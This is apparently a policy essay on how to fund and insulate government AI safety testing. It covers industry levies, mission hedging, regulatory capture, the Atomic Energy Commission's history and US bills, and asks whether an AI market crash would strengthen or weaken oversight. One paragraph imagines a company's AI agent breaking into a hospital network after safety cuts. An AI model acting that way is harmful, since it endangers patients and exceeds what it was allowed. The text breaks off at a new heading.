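Politicians have proposed much larger charges on AI, but mostly for other purposes. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Ron Wyden wanted a new excise tax, with some of the revenue going to workers who lose their jobs to AI, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to tax AI companies partly on their data centres' energy use and invest the money in workers. According to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026), Anthropic proposed a tax on itself, also for displaced workers. Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would take a one-time 50% equity stake in the largest AI companies, and would apply to new companies when their annual AI sales reached $200 million. The fund's commissioners would have to promote goals including public safety, workers' welfare and fair competition.

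The head of Mistral, a French AI company, suggested a levy of 1.0–1.5% of revenue from AI models sold in Europe, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*. The money would support cultural industries, and the companies would get more legal certainty over copyright in return. The proposal suggests what rate an AI executive considers bearable, and safety testing would need far less. But a general AI tax attracts many claimants, which puts safety funding at risk. The Asset's *Taxing AI to serve public good* listed safety research among several possible uses, including electricity grids, worker training and mental health. Unless the law reserves a share for testing, the testers would again have to compete for money every year.

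### Mission hedging

The best theoretical argument for letting safety budgets rise and fall with the industry comes from research on charitable endowments. Some foundations sell shares in companies whose activities they oppose, and others ignore their mission when investing. Roth Tran (2015), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, proposed a third strategy, mission hedging, in which a foundation buys more of these shares than an ordinary investor would. For example, a charity that fights lung cancer would hold extra tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares do well and the charity has more money when more people need its help.

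In Roth Tran's model, a foundation divides its endowment among several assets. An event then changes both the amount of harmful activity and the assets' returns, and the foundation spends whatever it now has on reducing the harm. Suppose it had moved a dollar from asset k to asset j beforehand. The change in the expected good it does is

Cov(M, rⱼ − rₖ) + E(M) × E(rⱼ − rₖ)

where rⱼ and rₖ are the two returns, M is the good that one more dollar would do, E means the average over possible outcomes, and Cov is covariance, which is positive when two things tend to rise together. The second term is the ordinary difference in expected returns, multiplied by what a dollar is worth on average. The covariance term is the hedge. It is positive if asset j does better than asset k when money is most useful, and if it is large enough, the foundation should buy j even at a lower expected return.

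This requires that an extra dollar do more good when there is more harm. Roth Tran described two ways this could happen. Damage may accelerate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or the remedy may work in proportion to the problem. An advertising campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit helps more people when there are more smokers.

*A generalized strategy of mission hedging* (Hillebrandt, 2018) extended the idea to AI safety donors, who could buy shares in technology companies, and illustrated it with a climate example. A foundation has $1 million, and mild and severe warming are equally likely. Fossil-fuel shares earn it $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, whereas a diversified portfolio earns $50,000 either way. If $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life under mild warming and 100 under severe warming, the fossil-fuel shares fund 3,050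 healthy years on average and the diversified portfolio 2,750. The hedge does 11% more good, although it earns 30% less on average. But this result depends on the assumption that money does ten times as much good under severe warming, and the diversified portfolio would do more good if the multiple were below four.

Hillebrandt also pointed out that a government could spend a fixed percentage of its tobacco tax on anti-smoking campaigns, so that their budget would grow with cigarette sales. A levy on AI revenue would work the same way, without the government having to own any shares.

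A simpler example shows what the argument needs. Suppose a boom and a bust are equally likely. An AI-linked asset pays 2 in a boom and 0 in a bust, while a diversified one pays 1 in both, so each pays 1 on average. Let V(boom) and V(bust) be the good that a safety dollar does in each case. The average good done is then

Linked: ½ × 2 × V(boom) + ½ × 0 × V(bust) = V(boom)

Diversified: ½ × V(boom) + ½ × V(bust)

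The linked asset does more good on average than the diversified one only if V(boom) is larger than V(bust). If a dollar does 3 units of good in a boom and 1 in a bust, the linked asset produces 3 units on average and the diversified one produces 2. If a dollar instead does 1 unit of good in a boom and 3 in a bust, the linked asset produces 1 unit on average and the diversified one still produces 2.

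So far we have assumed that every dollar does the same amount of good in a given year. In practice, testers run the most useful tests first, so the extra money in a doubled budget pays for less useful ones. Suppose the good done grows with the square root of the money, so doubling the budget does only 1.41 times as much good. A dollar must then be worth 2.4 times as much in a boom as in a stall for the linked asset to be the better choice.

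Staff costs also make a tied budget harder to justify. An evaluator can't dismiss its whole team in a bust and get the same people back afterwards. If booms and busts alternate, and the evaluator spends half a unit after each bust on hiring and training, it has only 1.5 units left for testing in the boom.

| Assumption | Average good from the linked asset | V(boom) must exceed V(bust) by a factor of |
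|---|---|---|
| Every dollar does equal good | 1.00 × V(boom) | 1.0 |
| Diminishing returns | 0.71 × V(boom) | 2.4 |
| Rehiring after each bust | 0.75 × V(boom) | 2.0 |
| Both | 0.61 × V(boom) | 4.4 |

These figures overstate the case against a levy, because its payments would be unlikely to fall to zero. If it paid 1.5 in a boom and 0.5 in a bust, diminishing returns alone would raise the factor to only 1.3. A levy with moderate swings is therefore much easier to defend than an endowment held mostly in AI shares. Some fixed costs even favour the linked asset, since two units in one year might pay for a laboratory that one unit a year could not.

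*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* distinguishes needing a bigger budget from getting more good from each dollar. An investor gains when returns rise and fall with the good done per dollar, whether or not they also move with how bad the world is. A boom could make AI more dangerous but safety money less effective, for example if testers' salaries doubled. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether the danger falls when investment does.

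Even if money is worth more in a boom, AI shares may be a poor hedge. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, an essay using data up to 2022, estimated that the correlation between a simple portfolio of AI shares and AI progress would be at most 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. An index of semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with AI benchmark scores, hardly better than the American stock market's 0.15. Under most of the essay's assumptions, a donor did better to put the next dollar into a diversified portfolio. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* adds that Roth Tran's proof shows only that a donor should hedge at least a little, not how much.

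AI was a small part of the big technology companies' business in 2022, so the link is probably closer now. But AI shares fell sharply in November 2026 even though AI was still improving. A levy on revenue or computing power has the advantage of depending on companies' activity rather than investors' opinions of them.

### The capture objection

Many people would object to industry money even if it tracked the need for oversight well, because it invites regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Council on Foreign Relations compared companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers before the 2008 financial crisis, who paid credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds. An issuer who expected a bad rating from one agency could try another, so every agency had a reason to be generous.

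FINRA has guarded against industry control with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, but that safeguard may not last. In November 2026, Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to allow an industry majority. The existing rule dates from a 1996 enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor, and the industry was trying to undo it just as Washington was considering FINRA as a model for AI. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026) concludes that self-regulatory bodies can be part of AI regulation but never all of it.

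The best reply is that a compulsory levy gives a company much less leverage than a voluntary grant. A donor who dislikes a report can decline to renew the grant, and a client can hire a friendlier auditor. The evaluator knows this, so nobody has to make a threat. With a levy set by law, the company owes the same amount whatever the report finds, and it can't choose another regulator. It would have to persuade legislators to change the law, which is slower and more public. It could also try that if taxpayers funded the regulator.

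I find this reply persuasive for New York's assessments, but it doesn't cover most of the other plans.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would fund accredited auditors through a fee that companies opt into. The clearinghouse would assign the auditors so that companies couldn't pick lenient ones, but companies could still choose not to take part. Hassabis' plan doesn't specify whether the industry's contributions would be compulsory.

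A levy also would not stop companies from capturing regulators in other ways. Regulators may hope for jobs at the companies they oversee, and they depend on those companies for information. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes limiting the damage by dividing up the funding. Only neutral, non-industry funders would pay for defining what counts as "safe" and "tested", while AI companies would pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use. A fall in industry money would then delay new tools but would not give companies a say over the standards. The standards would need other funding, however, so industry money could cover only part of the budget.

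## The case for insulating safety budgets from the industry

Critics of industry funding would pay for AI testing out of general taxation and protect the budget by law, so that it stayed the same whether AI companies were rich or struggling. They object even to a well-designed levy, because it would shrink the testers' budget in an industry downturn, when most of their work would remain.

### Why testers need steady money

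A testing team takes much longer to build than to lose. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists' plan for a bigger American centre, allows at least 18 months for the centre to reach full strength, with 80 to 150 technical staff. Some tests also need a very secure computing facility, because the testers must hold a copy of a company's model or use secret data about nuclear weapons, both of which foreign governments would like to steal. The facility might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, so securing it would probably take longer than equipping it.

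CAISI could lose much of its expertise in one bad year. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the centre's staff at 20 to 30 people, so five resignations would remove about a fifth of them. Replacing them would be hard because federal pay for non-executive staff was capped at $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer in the industry earned over $500,000. A slump would narrow that gap, but recruits would still have to learn methods that their predecessors had worked out on the job.

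AI models already on the market would stay in use during a downturn. A hospital that runs its appointments with an AI agent won't switch it off because Nvidia's shares have fallen, and criminals will keep looking for ways to misuse it. If the developer has laid off the people who fixed the agent's flaws, outside testers may have more to find.

A shortage of testers can also weaken a law without anyone voting to change it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require the American centre to evaluate frontier models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the deadline passed before the tests were complete. Under a rule like that, halving the testing staff would let developers legally release more untested models.

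A compulsory levy stops any one company from punishing the testers, but their jobs still depend on the industry as a whole doing well. Suppose they found that a training method used by every large developer made models unsafe. Reporting it could reduce the revenue of every company that paid the levy, and so reduce the testers' budget. They might well report it anyway, but supporters of insulated budgets don't want them to have a financial reason to hesitate.

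### The Atomic Energy Commission

Tax funding removes that motive, but a government backing the industry has its own reasons to dislike bad news. The United States had this kind of conflict in nuclear power for twenty years.

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the government's monopoly on atomic energy, which was then used mainly for weapons. In 1954 Congress opened the technology to private companies and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, called the AEC's duties "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

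Officials were in a hurry because they feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would get ahead. Energy shortages had little to do with it. One commissioner spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". From January 1955 the AEC offered utilities research in its national laboratories, subsidies for their own research and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel. The utilities would pay to build and run the plants. Many members of Congress thought this too slow, and in 1956 Congress nearly passed a bill that would have made the AEC build six reactors itself. The Commission therefore badly needed its private programme to produce results.

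The same agency was writing the safety rules, though it had little experience of how reactor metals would behave under stress and radiation. Willard Libby, another commissioner, warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" could stop nuclear power before it got started. The AEC chose a two-step licence. A company could start building once it had given "reasonable assurance" that it could operate the plant safely, and it had until fuel loading to answer the remaining questions. Construction could begin early, but by the second step the company would have paid for a reactor, so a refusal would have been very expensive.

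In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison submitted the first application under the Atomic Energy Commission's subsidy programme. They wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, a more complex and less familiar design than the usual water-cooled type, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commissioners granted the construction permit even though their panel of outside safety experts had reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The panel had also doubted that the applicants could settle the matter on their own schedule.

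The AEC later tried to separate the two jobs internally. It gave regulation its own director in 1961 and moved the regulatory staff to a different site in 1963, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Our History*, attacks on the AEC's safety record were so strong by 1974 that supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed the agency should be split. The House approved the final bill 372 to 1. In January 1975, the NRC took over regulation, and a new energy research agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over promotion.

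The NRC (2014) wrote that the country led the way in credible oversight by "separating the regulator from the promoter." That is the successor agency's opinion of its own creation, and Walker was the agency's historian. Walker also gives the AEC's side. Officials knew that one serious accident could destroy the industry, so they had a reason to care about safety even as promoters. The Detroit permit suggests that this reason wasn't strong enough when the Commission was in a hurry.

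The AEC was a government body spending public money, and it was compromised by the job Congress had given it, not by utilities paying for their own oversight. This suggests that replacing industry money with tax money would not be enough. The comparison with AI has limits, since the AEC also made bombs, owned the reactor fuel and could refuse a licence, while CAISI has no power to refuse approval. Several departments also share the job of promoting AI in the US.

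But that makes it hard to find a neutral home for the testers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that some lawmakers had considered moving the centre from the Commerce Department to Energy, War or State, because Commerce's main mission is economic growth. Energy is building AI data centres and the War Department is a major AI customer, so moving the centre to either might only replace one conflict of interest with another.

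### How insulation works

Supporters of insulating safety budgets have five main tools. A bill the House science committee approved in June shows how easily a government can adopt one without the others.

The first instrument is a founding statute, a law that creates the testing body and sets out its duties. Without one, a minister can rename the body, merge it or give it a different job. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the American centre a statute, and Transformer expects that to make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of the centre. The duties in the statute matter just as much. Under the bill, the centre would measure AI risks and also ensure continued American leadership in AI research and development. Congress gave the AEC a similar pair of duties in 1954. The bill would still create a conflict between the two duties, though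 a milder one than the AEC's because the centre would have no power to regulate.

A multi-year settlement grants several years of funding at once, so a crash in the second year doesn't cut funding for the third. It works best if the body has its own budget line, which stops the parent agency from spending the money on something else. CAISSI's funding is much less secure. According to Transformer, it has about $15 million this year, a third of it from a two-year loan. The $20 million a year in the House bill is only an authorisation.

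A director with a fixed term serves for a set number of years and can lose the job early only for a serious reason, such as misconduct. With a six-year term, a director can publish an unwelcome report and expect to be there the following year. The House bill lets the commerce secretary choose the director and sets no term. Even a fixed term might have offered weak protection, because the Supreme Court has in recent years widened the president's power to dismiss officials. The administration quickly removed Collin Burns, the director it hired in April, and Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher.

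A protected right to publish gives the testers a legal duty to release their findings by a deadline, leaving out any details that would help an attacker. It costs nothing and is probably the most useful of the five in a slump, when a government may want to protect a weak industry without openly cutting anything. It also makes the other four easier to check. The House bill, however, makes publication optional and forbids the centre to release a developer's information without that developer's consent. Companies that share their secrets voluntarily would stop if the centre could publish them, but a broad reading of the consent clause would give a company a veto over parts of a report about its own model.

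The last instrument is an endowment, a capital sum that the body invests and draws on to fund its work. A body that spends 4% of its endowment a year needs one worth 25 times its annual budget. CAISSI's regular $10 million budget would require an endowment of $250 million, and the Federation of American Scientists' larger centre would require $1.7–3.9 billion. The four hyperscalers spend that larger sum on capital projects in one or two days. Once a legislature has provided the capital, nobody has to vote for the budget again.

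An endowment falls with the markets even if its managers avoid AI shares. They can slow the resulting fall in spending by setting it each year at a fixed percentage of the fund's average value over the past three years. If the fund lost 30% and stayed there, spending would be 10% below its original level in the first year, 20% below in the second and 30% below in the third, which gives the testers time to adjust. The bigger difficulty is political, because a legislature that hesitates over $20 million a year is unlikely to provide $1 billion for an endowment.

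### Plans for a larger American centre

The Federation of American Scientists' plan is the most detailed. The centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Congress would authorise it for five years, with a multi-year appropriation and a separate budget line. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review the centre in the third year, early enough for lawmakers to act on the findings before the authorisation ran out. If Congress provided too little, the Federation suggests raising money through a NIST foundation. But if the foundation's donors were AI companies or people with fortunes in technology shares, the centre's budget could still depend on the industry.

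The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, would give the centre $50–100 million a year. The Federation proposes roughly the same budget, though the two want very different things from the centre. The Institute wants Congress to guard it against "political turnover", by which it means a future Democratic administration that might assign the centre work on diversity and bias. It would also make the centre a "front door" through which AI companies could ask for government help, including deregulation. Under that plan, insulating the centre would protect its work promoting the industry as much as its work on safety.

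Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first drafted the Great American AI Act, which would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. They then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which has been pending in committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a new under secretary for AI security who would license the private auditors that the largest developers would have to hire. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill gives this official no authorised budget and no special power to hire experts.

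| Proposal | Money for the public body | Duration | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year | 2027–2032, though the law lapses after five years | Founding statute |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million a year, plus set-up costs | Five years, then permanent for core work | Multi-year money and its own budget line |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million a year | Annual appropriation | Founding statute and a ban on diversity work |
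| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million a year | 2027–2029 | Founding statute and higher pay for experts |
| FRONTIER Act | None authorised | No funding period | Yearly outside report on whether private auditors are independent |

Transformer reports that the House bill stopped at $20 million because the appropriations committee had set that as the ceiling for the centre, and the rules kept lawmakers from going above it.

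### Objections to insulation

Protected bodies can outlive their purpose. If AI testing became routine, or private laboratories did it better, a centre with a permanent budget would have good reason to invent new work for itself, though the waste would be small. The House bill guards against this by lapsing after five years, but it could expire during a slump, when Congress has little time for AI. The Federation's design is better because it makes the authority for core testing permanent and requires periodic renewal for everything else.

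Losing touch with the technology seems a more serious danger. Testers who never work in the industry will soon be testing for outdated problems. The America First Policy Institute suggests giving the centre priority in a federal programme that brings in technologists for one or two years. It also proposes a reserve, starting at the Pentagon, whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. That would keep skills current, but a reservist might have to test their own employer's product. The Institute lists the rules that make officials sell their technology shares among the obstacles to hiring, but those rules also help insulate officials from the industry.

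Britain's AISI is some evidence that a tax-funded body can keep up. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on several 2026 models list flaws that AISI discovered but none that the American centre did. The American centre has less than a third of AISI's staff. But AISI has done this without a founding statute. It has had money, the support of ministers and close ties to the top of government, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

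That closeness raises a problem that supporters of insulation tend to overlook, which is that a government can ignore an independent tester. The American centre appears to have tested Anthropic's restricted models days before the administration blocked them in 2026, yet its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. The Federation would make the centre's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, and the House bill would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Both proposals would help the testers reach decision-makers without making them report to the White House, though an adviser who wants to keep access to the White House may start to soften bad news.

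Finally, tax funding is political. Whoever controls the appropriation can punish the testers, and in a state-backed boom that person may want the industry to succeed as much as any chief executive does. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, and it didn't need to cut the budget to do so. A statute offers some protection, because the White House can't repeal one by order. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that the NRC survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. But no legislature can bind its successors, and many people would not want it to, because voters should be able to change what their government spends money on.

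One way to respect that is to protect what testers find and publish, and let elected governments and their appointees decide how to respond. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and no federal official could restrict a model on those grounds any other way. This would give the power to stop a dangerous product to a department whose mission is economic growth. A private auditor who found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. Congress would receive every suspension order, but the bill's summary mentions no duty to tell Congress or the public when the secretary receives a warning and decides to do nothing.

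## The case that a stall is the moment to strengthen oversight

The American plans for a stronger testing centre were all still proposals in December 2026, despite wide support. Some campaigners think such plans would have a better chance after a crash, when AI companies would have less money and fewer allies. Others expect a crash to end them, because politicians would stop believing that AI matters enough to regulate.

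### A window after the crash

Remmelt (2025), in *Preparing for an AI Market Crash*, a series of three posts on the forum LessWrong, urged campaigners to prepare for a crash and use it to restrict AI companies. The second post, *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, explains how this might work. Once investors stop funding the companies, executives are short of money and distracted, so they resist new restrictions less. Journalists who used to admire them turn hostile, and the public gets angry about the wasted money and the harm the companies did. Campaigners could then win rules that lobbyists would have blocked a year earlier, but only if they had already built a movement, which takes years.

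Remmelt doubts that people who work on AI safety could lead the campaign. Many of them work inside institutions, advising on how to make powerful AI safe, and in a slump audiences would ridicule anyone who talked about powerful AI. The field also has few people who can broker agreement between artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and religious groups, who all have grievances against the industry but don't always like one another. It has no training in civil disobedience either, which Remmelt thinks the campaign may need. Remmelt therefore wants donors to fund a movement outside AI safety.

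The claim about lobbying is the weakest part of this argument. Commenters on the post objected that the big technology companies would survive a crash and could buy the AI companies that didn't. If Microsoft absorbed a failing OpenAI, for example, OpenAI's lobbyists would then work for a richer company. Remmelt replied that one leading company's failure would frighten investors away from the others. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show that Google or Microsoft would lose influence in Washington.

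Industries can also recover their political strength quickly. Jeff Hauser and Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project give two examples in The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026). Wall Street spent heavily against Barack Obama in 2012, four years after the government rescued the banks. Crypto companies benefited when the Biden administration rescued depositors at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, then spent record sums helping to elect Trump the following year. If AI companies recovered as fast, campaigners would have one to four years to strengthen oversight. The AI industry has already set up an election fund, so campaigners might have less time.

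The timing of a crash is also impossible to know in advance. Remmelt bet, at odds of $5,000 to $25,000, that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. According to comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion in January 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026, far beyond the bet's threshold, and the other party has asked Remmelt to pay. The argument could still hold if the predicted date is wrong, but a movement that plans to act during a crash has to keep its volunteers and donors until one comes.

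In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) makes a more conventional version of the argument that doesn't need a mass movement. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research centre, wants Congress to debate reforms now, because lawmakers in a hurry shelve anything that takes time to work out. He gave the 2008 financial crisis as an example in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had already proposed a consumer protection agency for finance, and Congress created one after the crisis. Many bigger ideas, such as banking at post offices, weren't properly discussed until about five years later. Vanderbilt Law School has since hosted Warren, now a Democratic senator, and Republican senator Marsha Blackburn to discuss a possible AI crisis.

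If Ramzanali is right, safety campaigners need a finished bill more than they need public support, and they already have several drafts. But a financial crash would make lawmakers think of financial rules first. Most of Ramzanali's own reforms concern debt, fraud, competition, workers and surveillance. The closest to safety testing is a new agency to regulate AI and digital markets, but Congress could easily create an agency that doesn't test models.

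### Safety conditions on rescue money

A government that lends to a struggling company can set terms without waiting for a new regulator. Most people writing about a rescue, though, oppose one. Scherer, writing for the Open Markets Institute, would send failing AI companies through ordinary bankruptcy and spend public money on workers, consumers and small businesses instead. Scherer also counts covert help as a bail-out, including relief from taxes or other legal obligations. By that definition, waiving a safety rule to help a struggling company is a bail-out.

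Right-wing opponents of a bail-out are just as firm. Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, recalled that the rescues of 2008 and 2009 helped create the Tea Party, the conservative movement against big government, and complained that Republicans were now leading the drift towards another rescue. Quartz reported that the left-wing congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the White House had both rejected an AI bail-out.

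Governments often break promises not to bail companies out in a crisis, so it makes sense to write the conditions for a bail-out in advance. Ramzanali also opposes a bail-out, but says that any relief should bring "commensurate public benefits", such as a public stake in the company. Quartz noted that Bernie Sanders' plan for public ownership would also give the government board seats and votes. Public directors could use those votes to protect a safety team, or to rush out a product to help the shares recover.

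The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* sets out conditions for data centres rather than model testing, but its enforcement rules would suit safety conditions well. Companies would have to use independent data to prove compliance, and the government would automatically recover some of its money if they broke the terms. The institute learned the need for such rules from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Many of that law's conditions were not legally binding, and officials weakened them when implementing it.

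*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a plan for failed banks and AI companies from the think tank New Consensus, gives safety much more prominence. A federal council would designate companies whose failure could disrupt hospitals, banks or government. If one failed, a new agency would seize it, wipe out the shareholders and turn it into a public research institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A failed AI lab would then work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and interpretability (studying what happens inside them). The agency could also freeze the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that creditors couldn't sell them to a hostile government.

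Bankruptcy courts exist to repay creditors, so the plan addresses a real gap. But New Consensus would also let the agency override a company's policy of destroying data in the event of insolvency. That would be a mistake if the company had promised to delete a model because it was too dangerous to keep. The government would also become a frontier AI developer, with the same mixture of duties that compromised the Atomic Energy Commission. Industry levies would pay for the conversion, so companies would be charged when many of them were short of cash.

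Five conditions would do the most for safety testing if a government attached them to a loan, a guarantee or a purchase of shares:

| Condition | What it would protect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government testers get access to every frontier model, including those used only inside the company | Testing that now depends on goodwill | Testers need enough staff to use the access |
| The company keeps a minimum level of staff and computing power for safety | Company safety teams | The company can relabel ordinary work as safety |
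| Model weights stay secure in a sale or bankruptcy | The public, if a dangerous model changes hands | Somebody has to decide which models to delete |
| Testers may publish their findings | Outside scrutiny of both company and government | Companies will claim that findings are trade secrets |
| The government pays in instalments, after independent checks | The other four conditions | A government that fears a collapse may pay anyway |

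Instalments would probably work better than clawbacks. Taking money back from a company close to failure could bankrupt it, and the company would know that the government wanted to avoid this.

None of these conditions would bind a company that didn't need rescuing. Google might get through a crash on its own money and keep building the most capable models without accepting the conditions. But governments already help companies that aren't in trouble. Ramzanali told Hendrix that 30 to 40 US states give data centres tax breaks, and worried that these, together with overpriced government contracts, could amount to a slow bail-out. Federal agencies could make access for testers a condition of their AI contracts now, while they still have several healthy companies to choose from.

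### The prediction of a backlash

In *Bubble Politics*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects a crash to damage nearly everyone who has asked politicians to take AI seriously. He thinks the technology would keep advancing, but that investors have made bets that can't all pay off. Some have bet that a few countries will run AI for the whole world, and others that every country will build its own data centres. As it becomes clear who is wrong, the losers sell. AI companies also depend on governments for permits, contracts and favourable treatment, so investors have another reason to sell if politicians hear that the bubble has burst and lose enthusiasm.

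Experts on advanced AI earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than most people expected. In a crash, politicians would look back at those predictions and conclude that the experts had exaggerated. Companies that made the boldest promises would suffer too, and so would policies to promote AI. Safety rules would be especially vulnerable, Leicht argues, because the case for the most ambitious ones rests on rapid progress and neither party naturally supports them. The right dislikes regulation, and the left distrusts Silicon Valley's claims about what AI will do.

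Leicht advises the people who made those predictions to keep quiet for a while, the opposite of Remmelt's advice. They could accurately explain that they had forecast technical progress, not share prices, but that would remind everyone of what they used to say.

A government could then go further and relax the rules it already has. Scherer expects AI companies to blame regulators and local opposition if their profits disappoint. Trump has already said that regulation could put AI companies out of business, and in a slump some of them would be close to failing. Unlike a loan, loosening a safety rule costs the treasury nothing. Ministers could do it without repealing a law, by delaying its start date or exempting more companies.

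This prediction was more convincing when Leicht made it, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Politicians were asking whether the model was a flop, so a crash then might have looked like proof that AI had stopped improving. By late 2026 AI was advancing so visibly that they were less likely to make that mistake. Britain had also increased its testing budget after security incidents, which gave ministers a reason for testing that didn't depend on forecasts. Politicians could still tire of the subject, particularly if voters were losing their jobs.

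### Whom the public would blame

Remmelt and Leicht give different advice, but both expect a crash to make people angrier with AI companies and less willing to listen to warnings about powerful AI. Remmelt thinks campaigners could use the anger to win strict rules anyway. Leicht fears that populist politicians would use it to push crude crackdowns and would ignore anyone with serious knowledge of the technology. A lot therefore depends on whether the anger is stronger than the unwillingness to listen, and on whether voters distinguish the people who sold AI from those who warned about it.

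Voters may not distinguish independent evaluators from AI companies, because some of the loudest warnings about AI have come from the people running those companies. Scherer treats talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as part of the hype that inflated the bubble, and titled another essay *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*. If voters come to agree, independent evaluators could suffer along with the companies, especially if they rely on donors who made their money in technology.

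The industry already faces plenty of hostility. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states on 3 November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* identified only one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. The national polling that TIME put to Trump suggests this hostility extends well beyond those places.

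However, these voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and pollution, and nobody asked them about testing AI models. They also voted during a boom. A crash would stop many of the projects they objected to, which might ease some of their anger. But their anger might grow if households had to keep paying for power lines and generators that utilities had built for data centres that never opened. The ballots show that people will vote against the industry when it affects their own town, which is useful to campaigners, but they are little evidence of how people would react to a crash.

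Public opinion after the 2008 rescue is a closer comparison, and it shows how easily people can misplace blame. Writing in The American Prospect, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis cite a Pew survey in which opponents of the bank bail-outs outnumbered supporters by 33 percentage points. Forty-seven percent of the public wrongly thought the policy had begun under Obama, though George W. Bush had signed it. Some of the anger at bankers fed the Tea Party, which wanted less government rather than more supervision. An AI rescue might similarly leave voters suspicious of any agency that worked closely with AI companies, including one that tested their models.

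During the November 2026 sell-off, critics, at least, focused on the industry. Common Dreams' *'Not One Dollar'* (2026) reported that, as Nvidia's shares fell, watchdog groups wanted lawmakers to rule out a rescue. Ten days later, Horowitz attacked the data centres' debts from the right. This mildly supports Remmelt's argument, though these critics already disliked the industry.

### Whether harm comes with the crash

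Losing money on AI shares doesn't show anyone that AI is dangerous. In 2008 banks failed because of bad loans, so regulators clearly needed to supervise lending more closely. An AI crash would probably come from too much debt and too little revenue, which safety testing would not have prevented.

A serious crash would hurt people economically, and many of them would blame AI. Ramzanali says job losses could be a cause, effect and scapegoat of a crash, since companies under pressure might replace staff with AI or claim they had. Voters who lost their jobs this way would have good reason to want limits on AI, but they would probably ask for unemployment benefits and job protection before better AI evaluations.

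Oversight laws could be easier to pass if an AI system also did something visibly harmful during the stall. Suppose a company cut its safety staff in a slump, and a few months later its agent broke into a hospital network. People who were angry with the company and people who had warned about its models would both want stronger oversight, and a bill that was already drafted could pass quickly. If the same incident happened three years into the slump, the anger might have faded and many of the people who test AI models might have left.

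Remmelt considered waiting for an incident like this, often called a warning shot, but decided a crash was more promising. Nobody knows when a warning shot will come, and one alarming enough to convince everybody would mean AI was already very dangerous. The industry might also keep its backing by promising safer versions. Remmelt adds that people don't reliably act sensibly after a disaster, which is true, but this also applies to financial crashes.

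Leicht sees one possible benefit in a small crash. It might break politicians' habit of judging AI by the products on sale, which hides some of the largest risks, such as those from models that companies use only internally. But a crash might also lead companies to release fewer products while still using their best models themselves, and the public could then easily think the danger had passed.

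## Whether the danger falls when investment falls

If AI became less dangerous in a slump, governments would have a good reason to spend less on testing it. A slump probably would reduce the danger in some ways, because companies short of money train fewer new models, and the worst fears about AI mostly concern models that nobody has built yet. But existing models would remain, and the companies that look after them would be under financial strain.

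### Why a slump might make AI safer

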